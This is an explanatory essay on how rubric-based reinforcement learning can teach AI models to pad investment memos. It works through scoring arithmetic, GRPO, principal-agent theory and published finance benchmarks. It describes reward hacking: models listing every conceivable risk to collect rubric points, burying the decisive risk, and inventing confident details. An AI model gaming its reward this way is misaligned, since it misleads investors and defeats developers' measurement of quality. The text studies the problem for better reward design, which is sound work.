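# Risk lists and checklist padding in investment memos written by AI models

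## What an investment memo is for and how a model is trained to write one

An investment memo recommends buying, selling or avoiding an asset and gives the reasons. Banks and brokers publish memos on listed companies as equity research reports, and analysts at investment funds write them for the colleagues who make the investment decisions. Language models now write them too. Developers increasingly train these models for open-ended writing with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a second model uses to score each text. A rubric for memos might give points for naming a currency risk, citing a coming product launch or including a particular valuation method. A memo can get many of those points by listing every conceivable risk, but such a list can be a poor guide to whether to buy the shares.

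### The parts of a memo

An investment memo helps an investor decide whether to own a company's shares, what they are worth and how much money to put in. An invented example is a memo on a toolmaker that earns 38% of its revenue from one customer, whose contract comes up for renewal in nine months.

Equity research reports have no industry-standard format, according to *Equity Research Report Essentials*, a guide from CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, but most share the same parts. *Deep FinResearch Bench*, a 2026 paper by Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues at JPMorgan, lists an overview of the company and its industry, a recommendation, a thesis, a financial analysis with forecasts, and the risks.

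The thesis is the few linked claims that, if true, make the recommendation right. For the toolmaker, the thesis might be that the share price reflects an expectation that the big customer will leave, but the customer would need two years to approve another supplier. It will therefore probably renew, and the shares are worth more than they cost. CFA Institute wants a memo that advises a trade to explain what the market has failed to price in and what will correct the mispricing. The second part is the catalyst, an event that the writer expects to move the price towards the memo's estimate of value. For the toolmaker, it would be the announcement of the renewal.

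The contract is also the obvious risk. A risk is decision-relevant if it would change the recommendation, the valuation or the position size were it to occur, and losing 38% of revenue could easily change all three. How much the risk matters depends partly on the reader. According to the guidance to CFA Institute's *Standard V(B) Communication with Clients and Prospective Clients* (2024), the same stock matters far more to an investor who would hold 90% of a portfolio in it than to one who would hold 2%.

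Some arithmetic shows why most risks are not decision-relevant. When Haque and colleagues graded reports, they turned each estimate of fair value into a signal: buy if the estimate stood at least 10% above the market price, sell if it stood at least 10% below, hold in between. Suppose that a memo values the toolmaker at $115 a share and the price is $100. A risk that takes 2% off the value leaves it near $113, still a buy. A risk that takes 10% off leaves $103.50, and the buy becomes a hold. (Real analysts rarely work with cut-offs this rigid, but they face the same question of whether a risk is big enough to move the answer.)

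### Putting a number on the company

Analysts have several ways to arrive at the $115. Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, defines a company's value under discounted cash flow as the present value of the cash it is expected to generate. In valuation by multiples, analysts take the ratio of price to a measure such as earnings or sales at comparable companies and apply it to the company they are valuing. In a sum-of-the-parts valuation, they value each division separately by either method and add up the results.

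The methods can disagree by a lot. Damodaran values the American conglomerate United Technologies using 2009 figures. Multiplying each of its six divisions' operating earnings by the median ratio for its sector gives $61.7 billion. Adjusting the ratios for each division's own margins or returns raises the total to $74.2 billion. A discounted cash flow for each division, less head-office costs, gives $75.7 billion, and one for the whole company gives $71.4 billion. The market valued the business at $52.3 billion.

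This is why CFA Institute advises using more than one model. The second method is worth including as a check because it could have given a value below the market price. Once several methods agree, another adds less unless it rests on different assumptions.

Risks should feed into the same calculation. One standard tool is sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes one input and sees how the result changes. For the toolmaker, that means running the valuation again without the big customer. CFA Institute's *Equity Valuation* places sensitivity analysis at the step where the analyst turns forecasts into a value. Haque and colleagues include this kind of connection in their definition of a coherent report, in which cross-references link assumptions, valuation and risks instead of leaving the risks in an isolated list.

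### Training on a rubric

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt a task, scoring the attempts and adjusting the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. No program can check an investment memo on the day the model writes it, and the share price a year later is a noisy measure of the memo's quality. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) presents rubrics as a way to apply reinforcement learning to tasks without a checkable answer.

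The now common form of the method comes from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific prompts, about 20,000 of each. None of the prompts were about finance, but the training loop would be the same for memos.

First, the model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to one prompt. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt. The answers differ because the model picks each word partly at random, so one memo on the toolmaker might focus on the contract while another lists exchange rates, tariffs and staff turnover.

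A separate language model, the judge, then reads each answer with the prompt's rubric and decides which criteria the answer meets. Another language model wrote the rubrics in advance from reference answers and was asked for 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood. Its two "essential" criteria are applying the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours. Three "important" criteria cover matters such as explaining why the first dose is only partial, one "optional" criterion covers interpreting a blood value, and one "pitfall" criterion covers the danger of overcorrection.

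The marks become a single number, the reward:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

$w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They worded the pitfalls so that an answer earns the points by avoiding the mistake. The weights for the bicarbonate question add up to 5.3. An answer that meets both essential criteria and avoids the pitfall, but meets no other criterion, scores 2.9 out of 5.3, or 0.55.

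Additive aggregation means scoring each criterion separately and adding up the weighted results. It lets a developer trace a low reward to the criterion that caused it. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge instead read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating from 1 to 10. The model trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on a medical benchmark than a model trained on the judge's ratings without a rubric.

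Last comes the update to the policy. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which compares each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt. If a group has $G$ answers with rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, answer $i$ gets an "advantage" of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four memos score 0.40, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.60. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update makes the last memo more likely and the first less likely, within limits that stop the policy from changing too much in one step or drifting too far from where it started. Over thousands of prompts, the policy shifts towards whatever the higher-scoring answers had in common.

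Because the formula divides by the spread, memos that scored 0.50, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.52 would have exactly the same advantages as the four above. In a group of near-ties, one minor criterion can therefore decide which memo wins, and the update is as strong as if the scores had been far apart. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) also explains that every word of an answer shares the same advantage. If a memo wins because it mentioned tariffs, the update also reinforces the surrounding paragraphs that added nothing to its score.

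The formula also helps to explain why developers like rewards with many components. When all the answers in a group get the same score, the advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Adding criteria, even small ones, can break these ties. Bansal and colleagues calculate that a pass-or-fail reward produces a tie 43% of the time when the policy makes eight attempts, each with a 10% chance of passing. In their experiment, a reward that mixed rubric marks with a measure of search quality separated the answers in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward.

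### The rubric is hidden from the policy

The policy does not normally receive the rubric. In the experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which also covered medicine and science, the policy received only the user's question during training, and the criteria went to the judge.

This makes a large difference to what the policy can learn. Mahmoud and colleagues also gave the model the criteria as plain instructions, before any training. A panel of three stronger models then scored its medical answers at an average of 0.75 out of 1, higher than the trained policy reached at any point without the criteria. Training on hidden rubrics had not taught the policy what each question's rubric contained. The policy could only learn habits that raise scores on average across thousands of rubrics. For a memo writer, mentioning currency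 risk whether or not it matters to the company could well be such a habit, since some of the hidden rubrics will have a line for it.

Whether this happens in finance is a separate question. Bansal and colleagues at the fund manager Vanguard trained a model with GRPO on a rubric distilled from expert judgements, but the model was trained to rewrite search queries. Their work shows that a finance firm has tried this kind of training, but not how many risks a trained model would list. The results from medicine would carry over only if memo rubrics rewarded mentions in much the same way, judges accepted a brief mention as enough, and extra length lowered the model's reward only slightly.

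### What counts as padding

An item in a memo is padding if an editor could delete it without having to change the valuation, the confidence behind it, the recommendation or the size of the position. A memo of any length can pass or fail this test.

Whether an item is padding does not depend on whether it is true. "The toolmaker faces competition" is true but, on its own, padding. A memo that wrongly says the renewal is nineteen months away has made a serious factual error, but the sentence is not padding, because the investor's timing depends on the renewal date. An item can also be both wrong and useless.

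Some text fails the deletion test but has to stay. FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports* is the main rule on equity research for American brokers. It requires them to disclose, among other conflicts, whether they managed a share offering for the company in the past 12 months. That disclosure may not change the valuation, but it is not padding in the sense used here. The rule also requires a clear explanation of any valuation method behind a price target and a fair presentation of the risks that may impede reaching the target, though it sets no number of risks. Its definition of a research report excludes internal communications that never reach customers, so the rule does not justify a long list of risks in a fund's in-house memo.

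Honest statements of uncertainty are easy to mistake for padding and cut. CFA Institute gives the example of a mining analyst who estimates from drilling samples that a company has more than 500,000 ounces of gold, then recommends the shares "based on the fact" that the gold is there. This breaks the standard because it presents an opinion as fact. A sentence that called the figure an estimate and gave a range would pass the deletion test, because it would change how much a reader should trust the valuation. "Actual results may differ from our expectations" would fail because it applies to any forecast.

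Applying the test takes judgement in borderline cases. Two risks that each look too small to matter may together ruin the investment, so an editor has to consider them as a pair. It can also be worth keeping a sentence that says the analyst checked an obvious worry and found it minor, because the worry might otherwise lead a reader to value the shares less.

### Two memos on the toolmaker

Now suppose that an investor receives two memos on the toolmaker, both with their facts right.

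Memo A is 1,400 words long. It lists three risks, including the loss of the big contract, with how much damage each would do, how likely it is and what sign to watch for. It includes one catalyst and uses two valuation methods.

Memo B is 4,000 words long, with nine catalysts and five valuation methods. It lists 20 risks in one sentence each, and the contract that brings in 38% of the company's revenue is number 14.

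## The arithmetic by which listing everything raises the score

Which of the two memos scores higher depends on what the score counts. Memo B can score higher under the most common way of adding up a rubric.

### A score that measures recall

Additive aggregation has already reached finance. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 finance and legal questions, professionals wrote criteria with weights from −10 to 10. The score of an answer is

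$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

The symbols mean the same as in the training reward, but weights can be negative. A criterion with a negative weight describes a flaw that loses an answer points. The denominator counts only the positive weights, so a perfect score is 1. *PRBench* tests models rather than training them, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training in medicine and other fields, gives the same calculation as the standard training reward.

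The formula measures recall, the share of the items on a reference list that a text contains. The score equals that share if all the weights are positive and equal, and a weighted version of it if they are unequal. The formula doesn't measure precision, the share of the items in the text that are on the list, because it doesn't divide by the number of items in the memo. A memo that names the eight risks on the rubric therefore gets the same score as one that names those eight and twelve others.

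Negative criteria help only a little, because the person writing the rubric has to foresee each digression. One example in *PRBench* deducts points from an answer that discusses Section 355 of the American tax code when it is irrelevant to the question. To penalise memo B this way, the writer would have to predict which irrelevant risks a model will list.

Researchers who evaluate question-answering systems ran into this problem more than 20 years ago. Voorhees (2003), in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, found that people agreed well enough on the basic concepts in a good definition to calculate recall. Precision was harder, and she used the length of the answer as a crude substitute. Later evaluations vary in what they do about it:

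- Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, score answers by the share of essential facts they contain and state plainly that this is recall only. The answers could be at most 400 words long, however, so a useless fact took up room that a useful one could have had.
- *Insider Knowledge* (2026) also reports the number of reference facts per sentence.
- *Conversational Gold* (2025) splits the answer itself into facts and calculates how many of them match the reference list.

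Precision can therefore be measured, at least roughly. The usual rubric reward leaves it out.

### Scoring the two memos

Suppose the rubric for the toolmaker has 16 criteria worth 54 points in total. The weights are invented, but they follow the scale in *PRBench*, where essential criteria get 8 to 10 points and "nice-to-have" details get 1 to 3. All the risks, catalysts and methods in memo A are on the rubric. Memo B has longer lists, which include every risk, catalyst and method on the rubric.

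| Criteria | Points each | Available | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a listed risk (8 criteria) | 3 | 24 | 9 | 24 |
| Mentions a listed catalyst (3) | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Uses a listed valuation method (3) | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Sizes the loss of the big contract (1) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ties the recommendation to the renewal (1) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **54** | **33** | **36** |

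Memo B scores higher, 0.67 to 0.61, despite missing the two most heavily weighted criteria. It gets 3 points for naming the contract at number 14, the same as for any other risk on the rubric. Its 12 other risks, six other catalysts and two other valuation methods do not lower its score.

This happens because points of one kind can make up for missing points of another. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) says that a weighted sum "treats all gains as mutually compensatory". Memo A leads by 18 points on analysis, but memo B makes up for that with 21 points for mentions.

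If the rubric had two fewer of the risks that only memo B mentions, memo B would score 30 points and lose. But memo A's author would still have a reason to pad, because appending memo B to memo A produces a 5,400-word document that scores 54 out of 54.

### What a risk is worth when the rubric is hidden

The policy does not see the rubric, so it cannot know which eight risks will earn points. Let $p$ be the probability that a given risk is on the rubric, and $q$ the probability that the judge gives credit for a brief mention if it is. The criterion carries $w$ of the rubric's $W$ points. Listing the risk then raises the expected score by

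$$\frac{p\,q\,w}{W}$$

With $p = 0.5$, $q = 0.9$, $w = 3$ and $W = 54$, the gain is 0.025. It is smaller for an unlikely risk but never negative. If mentioning a risk carries no penalty, every risk with any chance of being on the rubric is worth listing. This holds even if the risks are related, because expected gains add up. Training pushes the policy toward listing them all, even if it never does this calculation.

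If a memo loses one point for each risk it names without supporting evidence, a bare mention raises its expected score only if $pqw$ is greater than 1, so $p$ must be above $1/(0.9 \times 3)$, or 0.37. (If the penalty applied only to risks missing from the rubric, the threshold would be 0.27.) The following example applies the rule to five risks with invented probabilities.

| Risk | Chance it is on the rubric | Expected points | After the charge |
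|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the big customer | 0.90 | 2.43 | +1.43 |
| Competition | 0.60 | 1.62 | +0.62 |
| Exchange rates | 0.40 | 1.08 | +0.08 |
| Staff turnover | 0.20 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Flood at the main plant | 0.10 | 0.27 | −0.73 |

The penalty shortens the list, but it doesn't favor the risks that matter most to the decision, because $p$ is the chance that a risk is on the rubric, not the chance that it would change the investment. "Competition" stays on the list because rubric writers often include it, even though it applies to nearly every company. If a company's main plant were uninsured and stood on a flood plain, a memo that documented this would avoid the penalty, but its expected gain from mentioning the risk could still be only 0.27 points.

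The value of $q$ also needs care, because judges sometimes give credit for things that are not there. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu et al., 2026) shows that a criterion's actual influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average score when the criterion is met and its average score when it is not. With the small model Mistral-7B as judge and yes-or-no marks, the gap averaged 0.71 on one dataset. Setting $q$ to 0.71 instead of 0.9 raises the threshold from 0.37 to 0.47.

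The gap also varied between criteria. Fan and colleagues attribute such differences partly to ambiguity, since a judge scores some criteria more decisively than others. This could favour lists, because it is easier to check whether a memo names exchange rates than whether it has sized the loss of a contract sensibly. If the gaps were 0.9 and 0.5, the 3-point mention would effectively be worth 2.7 points and the 10-point analysis 5. The analysis would then count for less than twice as much as the mention, although its assigned weight is more than three times as large.

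### How training magnifies small gains

Even an expected gain of 0.025 can change how a model writes because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, which can make a small lead count as much as a large one, as the near-tied memos showed earlier. If 15 of 16 memos tie, a memo that beats them by the 2 points for a catalyst gets the same advantage as one that beats them by the 10 points for analyzing the contract. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) derives a similar result for models that recommend products, where a suggestion that matches one of 40 people's choices can get the same advantage as one that matches all 40. The paper calls this a worst case, and in one of its experiments training worked normally once the length of the lists was under control.

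In most groups the memos differ in several ways at once, so a criterion's influence depends on both its weight and how much the memos vary on it. Suppose the policy sizes the contract loss properly in 5% of its memos, and the number of rubric risks it names has a standard deviation of two. The risk mentions then contribute 36 to the variance of the score in points, and the 10-point criterion for sizing the loss contributes 4.75. If the two vary independently, the mentions account for 88% of their combined variance. In 44% of groups of 16, no memo sizes the loss properly, so the heaviest criterion on the rubric has no effect on the update.

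The difficulty of a criterion matters a great deal. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that a model can easily mention a standard item, because it learned to do so before rubric training began, but cannot reliably do the reasoning needed to make the right medical decision. When the researchers edited medical answers from a model that had not had rubric training, naming one concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

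Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, left out the division by the spread of scores, as Dr. GRPO does, when they trained models on writing and decision-support tasks. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better results without the division when rewards are noisy and close together, since dividing by a small spread also magnifies the judge's random errors. Without the division, the push to list an extra risk is proportional to the points that risk earns, so it is weaker but still favours the longer list.

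Tied scores don't change the policy, so once it always names all eight risks on the rubric, the 24 points for them stop affecting training. Dropping the 12 useless risks doesn't raise a memo's score, and dropping a useful one by mistake lowers it, so training can easily lengthen the list but does little to shorten it.

If all the memos collect the same points for mentions, this could also help the analysis, because the two heavy criteria then decide which memo wins, provided that at least one memo meets them. If none does, every memo scores 36 and the policy learns nothing. A rubric that separates the best memos from the merely good ones therefore has some value even under a weighted sum. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces over-optimisation to rewards that cannot make this distinction, and reports that rubrics designed to do so reduce the problem substantially.

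### The economics of paying for what is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes a similar problem in people. An employer pays a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. One example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores, which measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. Higher pay for test scores may make the teacher work harder, but it also moves effort away from whatever the tests leave out.

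In the simplest version of their model, where the teacher does not mind an uncertain income, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of slightly more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. $C_{12}$ is how much more costly effort on one task becomes when the teacher does more of the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly the cost of effort on the unmeasured task rises as the teacher does more of it. Suppose $B_1$ is 3 and $B_2$ is 10. If $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is 0.2, the best rate of pay is 1, well below the 3 that the measured task is worth. If the ratio is 0.5, the best rate is −2, so the employer would prefer to discourage the measured task. If doing one task makes the other easier and the ratio is −0.2, the best rate is 5.

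Their best-known result is more extreme. They imagine a building contractor whose punctuality can be measured but whose attention to detail can't, and a job that is worthless without that attention. The best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, because any such bonus would lead the contractor to put all their effort into meeting the deadline.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI training. They assume that a model has a limited budget of effort and behaves as if it were maximising a mixture of the score and what its developer wants. They prove that qualities left out of the score get no more effort than they should, and usually less. Suppose, for example, that an investor values coverage and focus equally, the score rewards only coverage, and the model gives equal weight to the score and the investor's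 wishes. Coverage then counts twice as much as focus to the model. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the model puts 80% of its effort into coverage, while the investor would have wanted 50%.

In investment memos, the theory explains the neglect of focus and brevity, because no criterion on the toolmaker's rubric measures them. It explains less about why memo B misses the two criteria worth the most points, since the rubric does measure those. Memo B misses them because they are hard to meet and easier points can replace theirs.

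The theory also assumes that the tasks compete for the worker's effort. But a model with room for 5,400 words can write both the analysis and the list, and looking for many risks might even help it find the important one. In that case, the reader's attention is the limited resource, and neither the model's word budget nor the score accounts for the effort an investor spends reading through 13 other risks before reaching the contract.

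A fixed wage would not work for training a model. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor does some good work without a bonus, but a model that gets the same reward for every memo learns nothing. They also show that an employer can encourage a task by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. In a rubric, that means giving fewer points for mentioning a risk.

A further test is whether trained models do more of what earns reward. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models on general prompts, using learned reward models instead of rubrics. Neither reward model penalised answers that agreed with a user's mistake, but neither gave them extra reward, and training did not make them more common. One reward model did give higher scores for confident details, and the models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent things in at least 97% of tests.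 If memos work the same way, the missing precision term allows padding, but padding grows because mentions earn points.

### When a long list is the right answer

Some readers, such as an analyst screening a company for the first time, need a broad list of risks. Suppose that checking a possible risk takes $200 worth of time and that missing a fatal one would cost $1 million. If a check would reliably reveal the problem, it is worth making whenever the chance of a fatal problem is above 1 in 5,000. At that stage a list of 20 risks is a sensible checklist, and recall is a good way to score it. The final memo comes after the checks, when most of the 20 have turned out not to matter.

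A broad list of risks is also worth more when losses are much larger than gains. A lender who earns 6% a year on a loan and loses everything if the borrower fails needs a year's interest from about 17 good loans to make up for one bad one. Such a lender has more reason than a shareholder to want unlikely risks in the memo.

Some evidence from science suggests that a weighted sum works well when breadth is the aim. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared it with a reward that gives credit for a group of criteria only when the answer meets all of them. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions that favours broad answers, the weighted sum scored slightly higher, with 62.9 against 61.1 for a smaller model and 65.8 against 64.9 for a larger one.

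A fund could therefore have one model draw up the screening list, with recall as its reward, and another write the memo under a different score. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the rest to another. Their result is about people, so the fund would have to test whether it holds for models. Even a lender who wants all 20 risks in the final memo would want the contract that brings in 38% of revenue listed first, but the weighted sum gives no points for order.

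## What published finance rubrics give points for

The toolmaker's invented rubric gave 36 of its 54 points for naming risks and catalysts and for including valuation methods. Real finance rubrics vary a lot. Some have many criteria that a text can meet by naming an item, while others mostly check whether the figures are right. Of the five benchmarks described below, only *PRBench* deducts points.

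None of the five covers only investment memos. The 600 finance tasks in *PRBench* are questions to a chat assistant. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) gives AI models the work of junior investment bankers, such as building a spreadsheet to value a merger. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is closer to memos because it uses reports that answer questions like which of two companies is the better investment.

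### Instructions to the rubric writers

For each *PRBench* task, a professional wrote between 10 and 30 criteria, with a median of 16 in finance. Akyürek and colleagues told the writers to make each criterion "atomic", so that it tests one thing, and the whole set "thorough enough to cover all aspects of a perfect response". Atomic criteria are easier to grade, and a thorough rubric is less likely to miss a serious flaw.

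Together, however, the demands for atomic criteria and for thoroughness can turn an argument into a list of separate points. Suppose memo A argues that losing the big contract would take a certain amount off the toolmaker's value and that the shares would then no longer be worth buying. A rubric writer who splits this into atomic criteria gets one for mentioning the contract, one for sizing the loss and one for drawing the conclusion. A memo can then earn points for mentioning the contract without sizing the loss or drawing the conclusion. The demand for thoroughness also gives the rubric writer a reason to add criteria for exchange rates, competition and staff turnover. An atomic criterion can require more than a mention, though. "Values the shares at $70 to $80 without the big customer" tests one thing, and a passing reference wouldn't meet it.

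Each finance criterion belongs to one of seven categories. "Risk & Regulatory Disclosure" gives points for describing financial or compliance risks connected with the question or the method. "Supplemental Insight" gives points for relevant information "beyond the primary objective" of the question, although its definition limits this to what a reliable answer needs. The other five cover accuracy, showing the working, handling uncertainty, practical usefulness and following instructions. No category covers brevity or putting the most important point first. The closest is accuracy, which by definition includes the correct use of materiality, the accounting principle that an item matters if it is big enough to affect a decision.

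The scale can penalize padding. Its "slightly detrimental" level, worth −1 to −3 points, includes "irrelevant tangents", so a tangent that the rubric's writer anticipated loses about as many points as a nice-to-have detail earns. Akyürek and colleagues chart the weights but don't report what share are negative. They note that penalties are naturally smaller for supplemental insight than for accuracy, and many surplus items would fall under supplemental insight. The one finance rubric they print in full has no negative criteria.

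Other experts later reviewed the criteria and agreed with 93.9% of them. They judged separately whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed. An expert could accept all 16 criteria and still think that three of them are enough to answer the question.

A reader can't infer much about an answer's length from its score, either. Kimi K2 Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT OSS 120B and Grok 4 Fast Reasoning got similar scores in finance, but Kimi's answers were substantially shorter. The three wordiest of the 20 models wrote nearly twice as much as the best-scoring ones. Length alone therefore doesn't buy a high score, but someone who chooses a model by its score may get far more to read for the same result. (These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show what training on such a rubric does to length.)

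Lau and colleagues' rubrics are much longer, averaging 150 criteria per task. When several bankers graded the same piece of work, they pointed out very different flaws and kept finding details that shorter rubrics did not cover. To make the rubrics more consistent, the researchers gave the bankers draft criteria from a language model, templates with blanks for key figures, and targets for how much each category should count. A criterion is worth 1 point if it is nice to have, 3 if minor, 5 if major and 10 if critical.

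### Mentions, substance and penalties

A criterion rewards a mention if a text can meet it by naming something, and substance if the text has to get a figure, a link or a piece of reasoning right. A penalty takes points away. In the table, the Uber and merger tasks come from Lau and colleagues, and the bank and legal tasks from Akyürek and colleagues.

| Task | Criterion | Points | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
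| Value Uber from its expected cash flows | "Total Enterprise Value = $84,508.50mm +/- 5%" | 10 | Substance |
| Value Uber from its expected cash flows | Treats each year's cash as arriving mid-year | 5 | Substance |
| Model a merger of Raytheon and General Dynamics | Balance sheet balances in every period | 10 | Substance |
| Keep a bank liquid during a market shock | Uses emergency borrowing in the right order | 7 | Substance |
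| Keep a bank liquid during a market shock | Recommends borrowing arranged in advance | 7 | Mention |
| Keep a bank liquid during a market shock | States at least five of seven listed assumptions | 7 | Mention |
| Defend a client who filmed a police officer | Mentions the case State v. Gerring | Negative | Penalty |

Lau and colleagues print 11 different criteria. Ten of them check that a figure or part of a spreadsheet is correct, properly built or consistent with the rest, and the other requires a blue colour palette in a slide deck. In one merger task, a model added $75 million of synergies (cost savings from combining two companies) to revenue when it should have subtracted them from expenses, so it failed the criterion "Synergy assumptions must flow through pro forma correctly". It would have passed a criterion that only required it to mention the savings.

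The researchers chose these examples, so they are weak evidence about the whole benchmark. A sample of 1,356 criteria from 13 tasks gives a better idea. Technical correctness accounts for 26% of them, internal consistency for 10% and presentation for 34%. Only 11 concern risk and compliance, fewer than one per task. (Lau and colleagues also write that every rubric has several criteria in each category, which is hard to square with that number.)

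A model would gain almost nothing on this benchmark by listing risks. This may be due more to the tasks than to the bankers' dislike of lists, since 86 of the 100 tasks call for a spreadsheet and only one calls for a Word document. A rubric for memos would need more criteria on risk, and those criteria could easily be less demanding than a check on a balance sheet.

Lau and colleagues divide the points earned by the maximum, so points for presentation can make up for missing essentials. They warn that work scoring above 95 out of 100 may be unfit to send to a client. Bankers checked that failing any one of the critical criteria would make the work unacceptable. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored about 58 on average but met every critical criterion in only 2% of tasks.

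The rubric for the bank question is closer to a list. The user asks which early warnings a bank should set and how it should keep enough liquid assets. The rubric has 17 criteria worth 124 points. Six of them, worth 48 points (39% of the total), set a quota, such as at least three live metrics or at least two payment deadlines.

A quota appears to limit the reward for listing, because a sixth assumption earns nothing once an answer has five. During training, though, the policy wouldn't know which seven assumptions are on the list. If an answer includes each of them independently with probability $p$, its chance of meeting the criterion is

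$$P(\text{at least 5 of 7}) = \sum_{k=5}^{7} \binom{7}{k} p^k (1-p)^{7-k}$$

With $p = 0.5$ the chance is 23%. If a longer answer raises $p$ to 0.8, the chance rises to 85%. A policy could therefore learn to name more assumptions than the quota requires. The user may want this in a bank's emergency plan. The same kind of criterion in a memo rubric, such as "names at least five of the following risks", would reward memo B for listing 20 risks.

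### Criteria drawn from models' own reports

Luan and colleagues wanted to produce rubrics without paying experts to write them. They took 104 questions from users of a financial research service and collected a report on each from ten AI products. Language models then wrote 14,450 yes-or-no criteria based on those reports, about 139 per question.

The researchers kept a criterion only if three judge models agreed on whether each of the ten reports met it, which left 3,687 criteria. They then dropped any criterion that all ten reports met or all ten failed, which left 2,600, or 25 per question.

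The second filter removed 1,087 criteria. Every report met 1,056 of these, and no report met the other 31. Luan and colleagues say the imbalance arises because models tend to write broad checks that many reports pass.

Another explanation is that criteria based on reports mostly describe what those reports already contain. If all ten reports on the toolmaker list competition as a risk, competition will probably become a criterion. If none of them works out what the company would be worth without its big customer, the model writing the rubric would have to generate that criterion without an example. The 1,056 to 31 split fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Judges may agree more readily on easy criteria, so the first filter may already have removed many hard ones. Luan and colleagues print no sample criteria, so it is unclear how many reward a mere mention.

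The second filter removes some generic items, but it can also remove important ones. Suppose all ten reports on the toolmaker mention competition, three mention a flood at the main plant, and none quantifies the loss of the contract. If the candidate rubric covers all three points, the filter keeps only the flood. Dropping competition is good because the point is generic. Dropping the contract analysis makes sense for ranking the ten products, because a criterion that none of them meets can't separate them, but it would be a bad choice for training, because the model most needs to learn that analysis. A memo that listed every risk named in any of the ten reports would also meet every remaining criterion that rewards a mention.

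The rubrics cover more than completeness. In a sample that the researchers used to test one judge's stability, 25% of the evaluations concerned comprehensiveness, 39% insight and 19% readability. Some readability criteria might favour a shorter report. Dropping the criteria that every report met or every report failed widened the gap between the best and worst products from 25.6 to 36.4 percentage points, without changing the products' ranking. Criteria that every answer meets already have no effect in GRPO.

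### Partial credit and expected values

A rubric can still include a risk without giving full points for naming it. Xiao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FinanceHarness*, do this in FinanceGym, a benchmark of 400 research questions with about six criteria each. The judge gives each criterion a score from 0 to 4:

- 0: not addressed
- 1: mentioned
- 2: partial
- 3: substantive
- 4: fully grounded

With $n$ criteria and a score of $g_j$ on criterion $j$, a report gets

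$$s = \frac{\sum_j g_j}{4n}$$

A bare mention therefore earns a quarter of the credit. On the toolmaker's rubric, memo B's eight one-sentence risks would earn 6 points instead of 24. Memo A would keep all 9 points for its three risks if the judge found them fully grounded. With the other criteria unchanged, memo A would win 33 to 18 instead of losing 36 to 33.

Even a quarter of the credit raises the score, so a policy with room to spare would gain by adding the list. FinanceGym also tests foresight with criteria about events that happened after the cutoff date for the model's sources. But a report that mentions 20 possible developments is more likely to include the one that occurred than a report that mentions only three, and the formula doesn't deduct points for the 19 that didn't happen.

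*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) puts the right answer into the criterion. A language model researches the question using only sources up to a fixed date, then writes criteria with expected values and, for numbers, a tolerance. A model from a different developer reopens the sources and recalculates the values. A program checks that the points add up to 100 and that more than half go to what the question asks for, with the rest for supporting steps. In a rubric about the shopping company QVC's debt, this review raised the two ratios in the question from 25 points each to 30 and cut an intermediate figure from 25 to 15.

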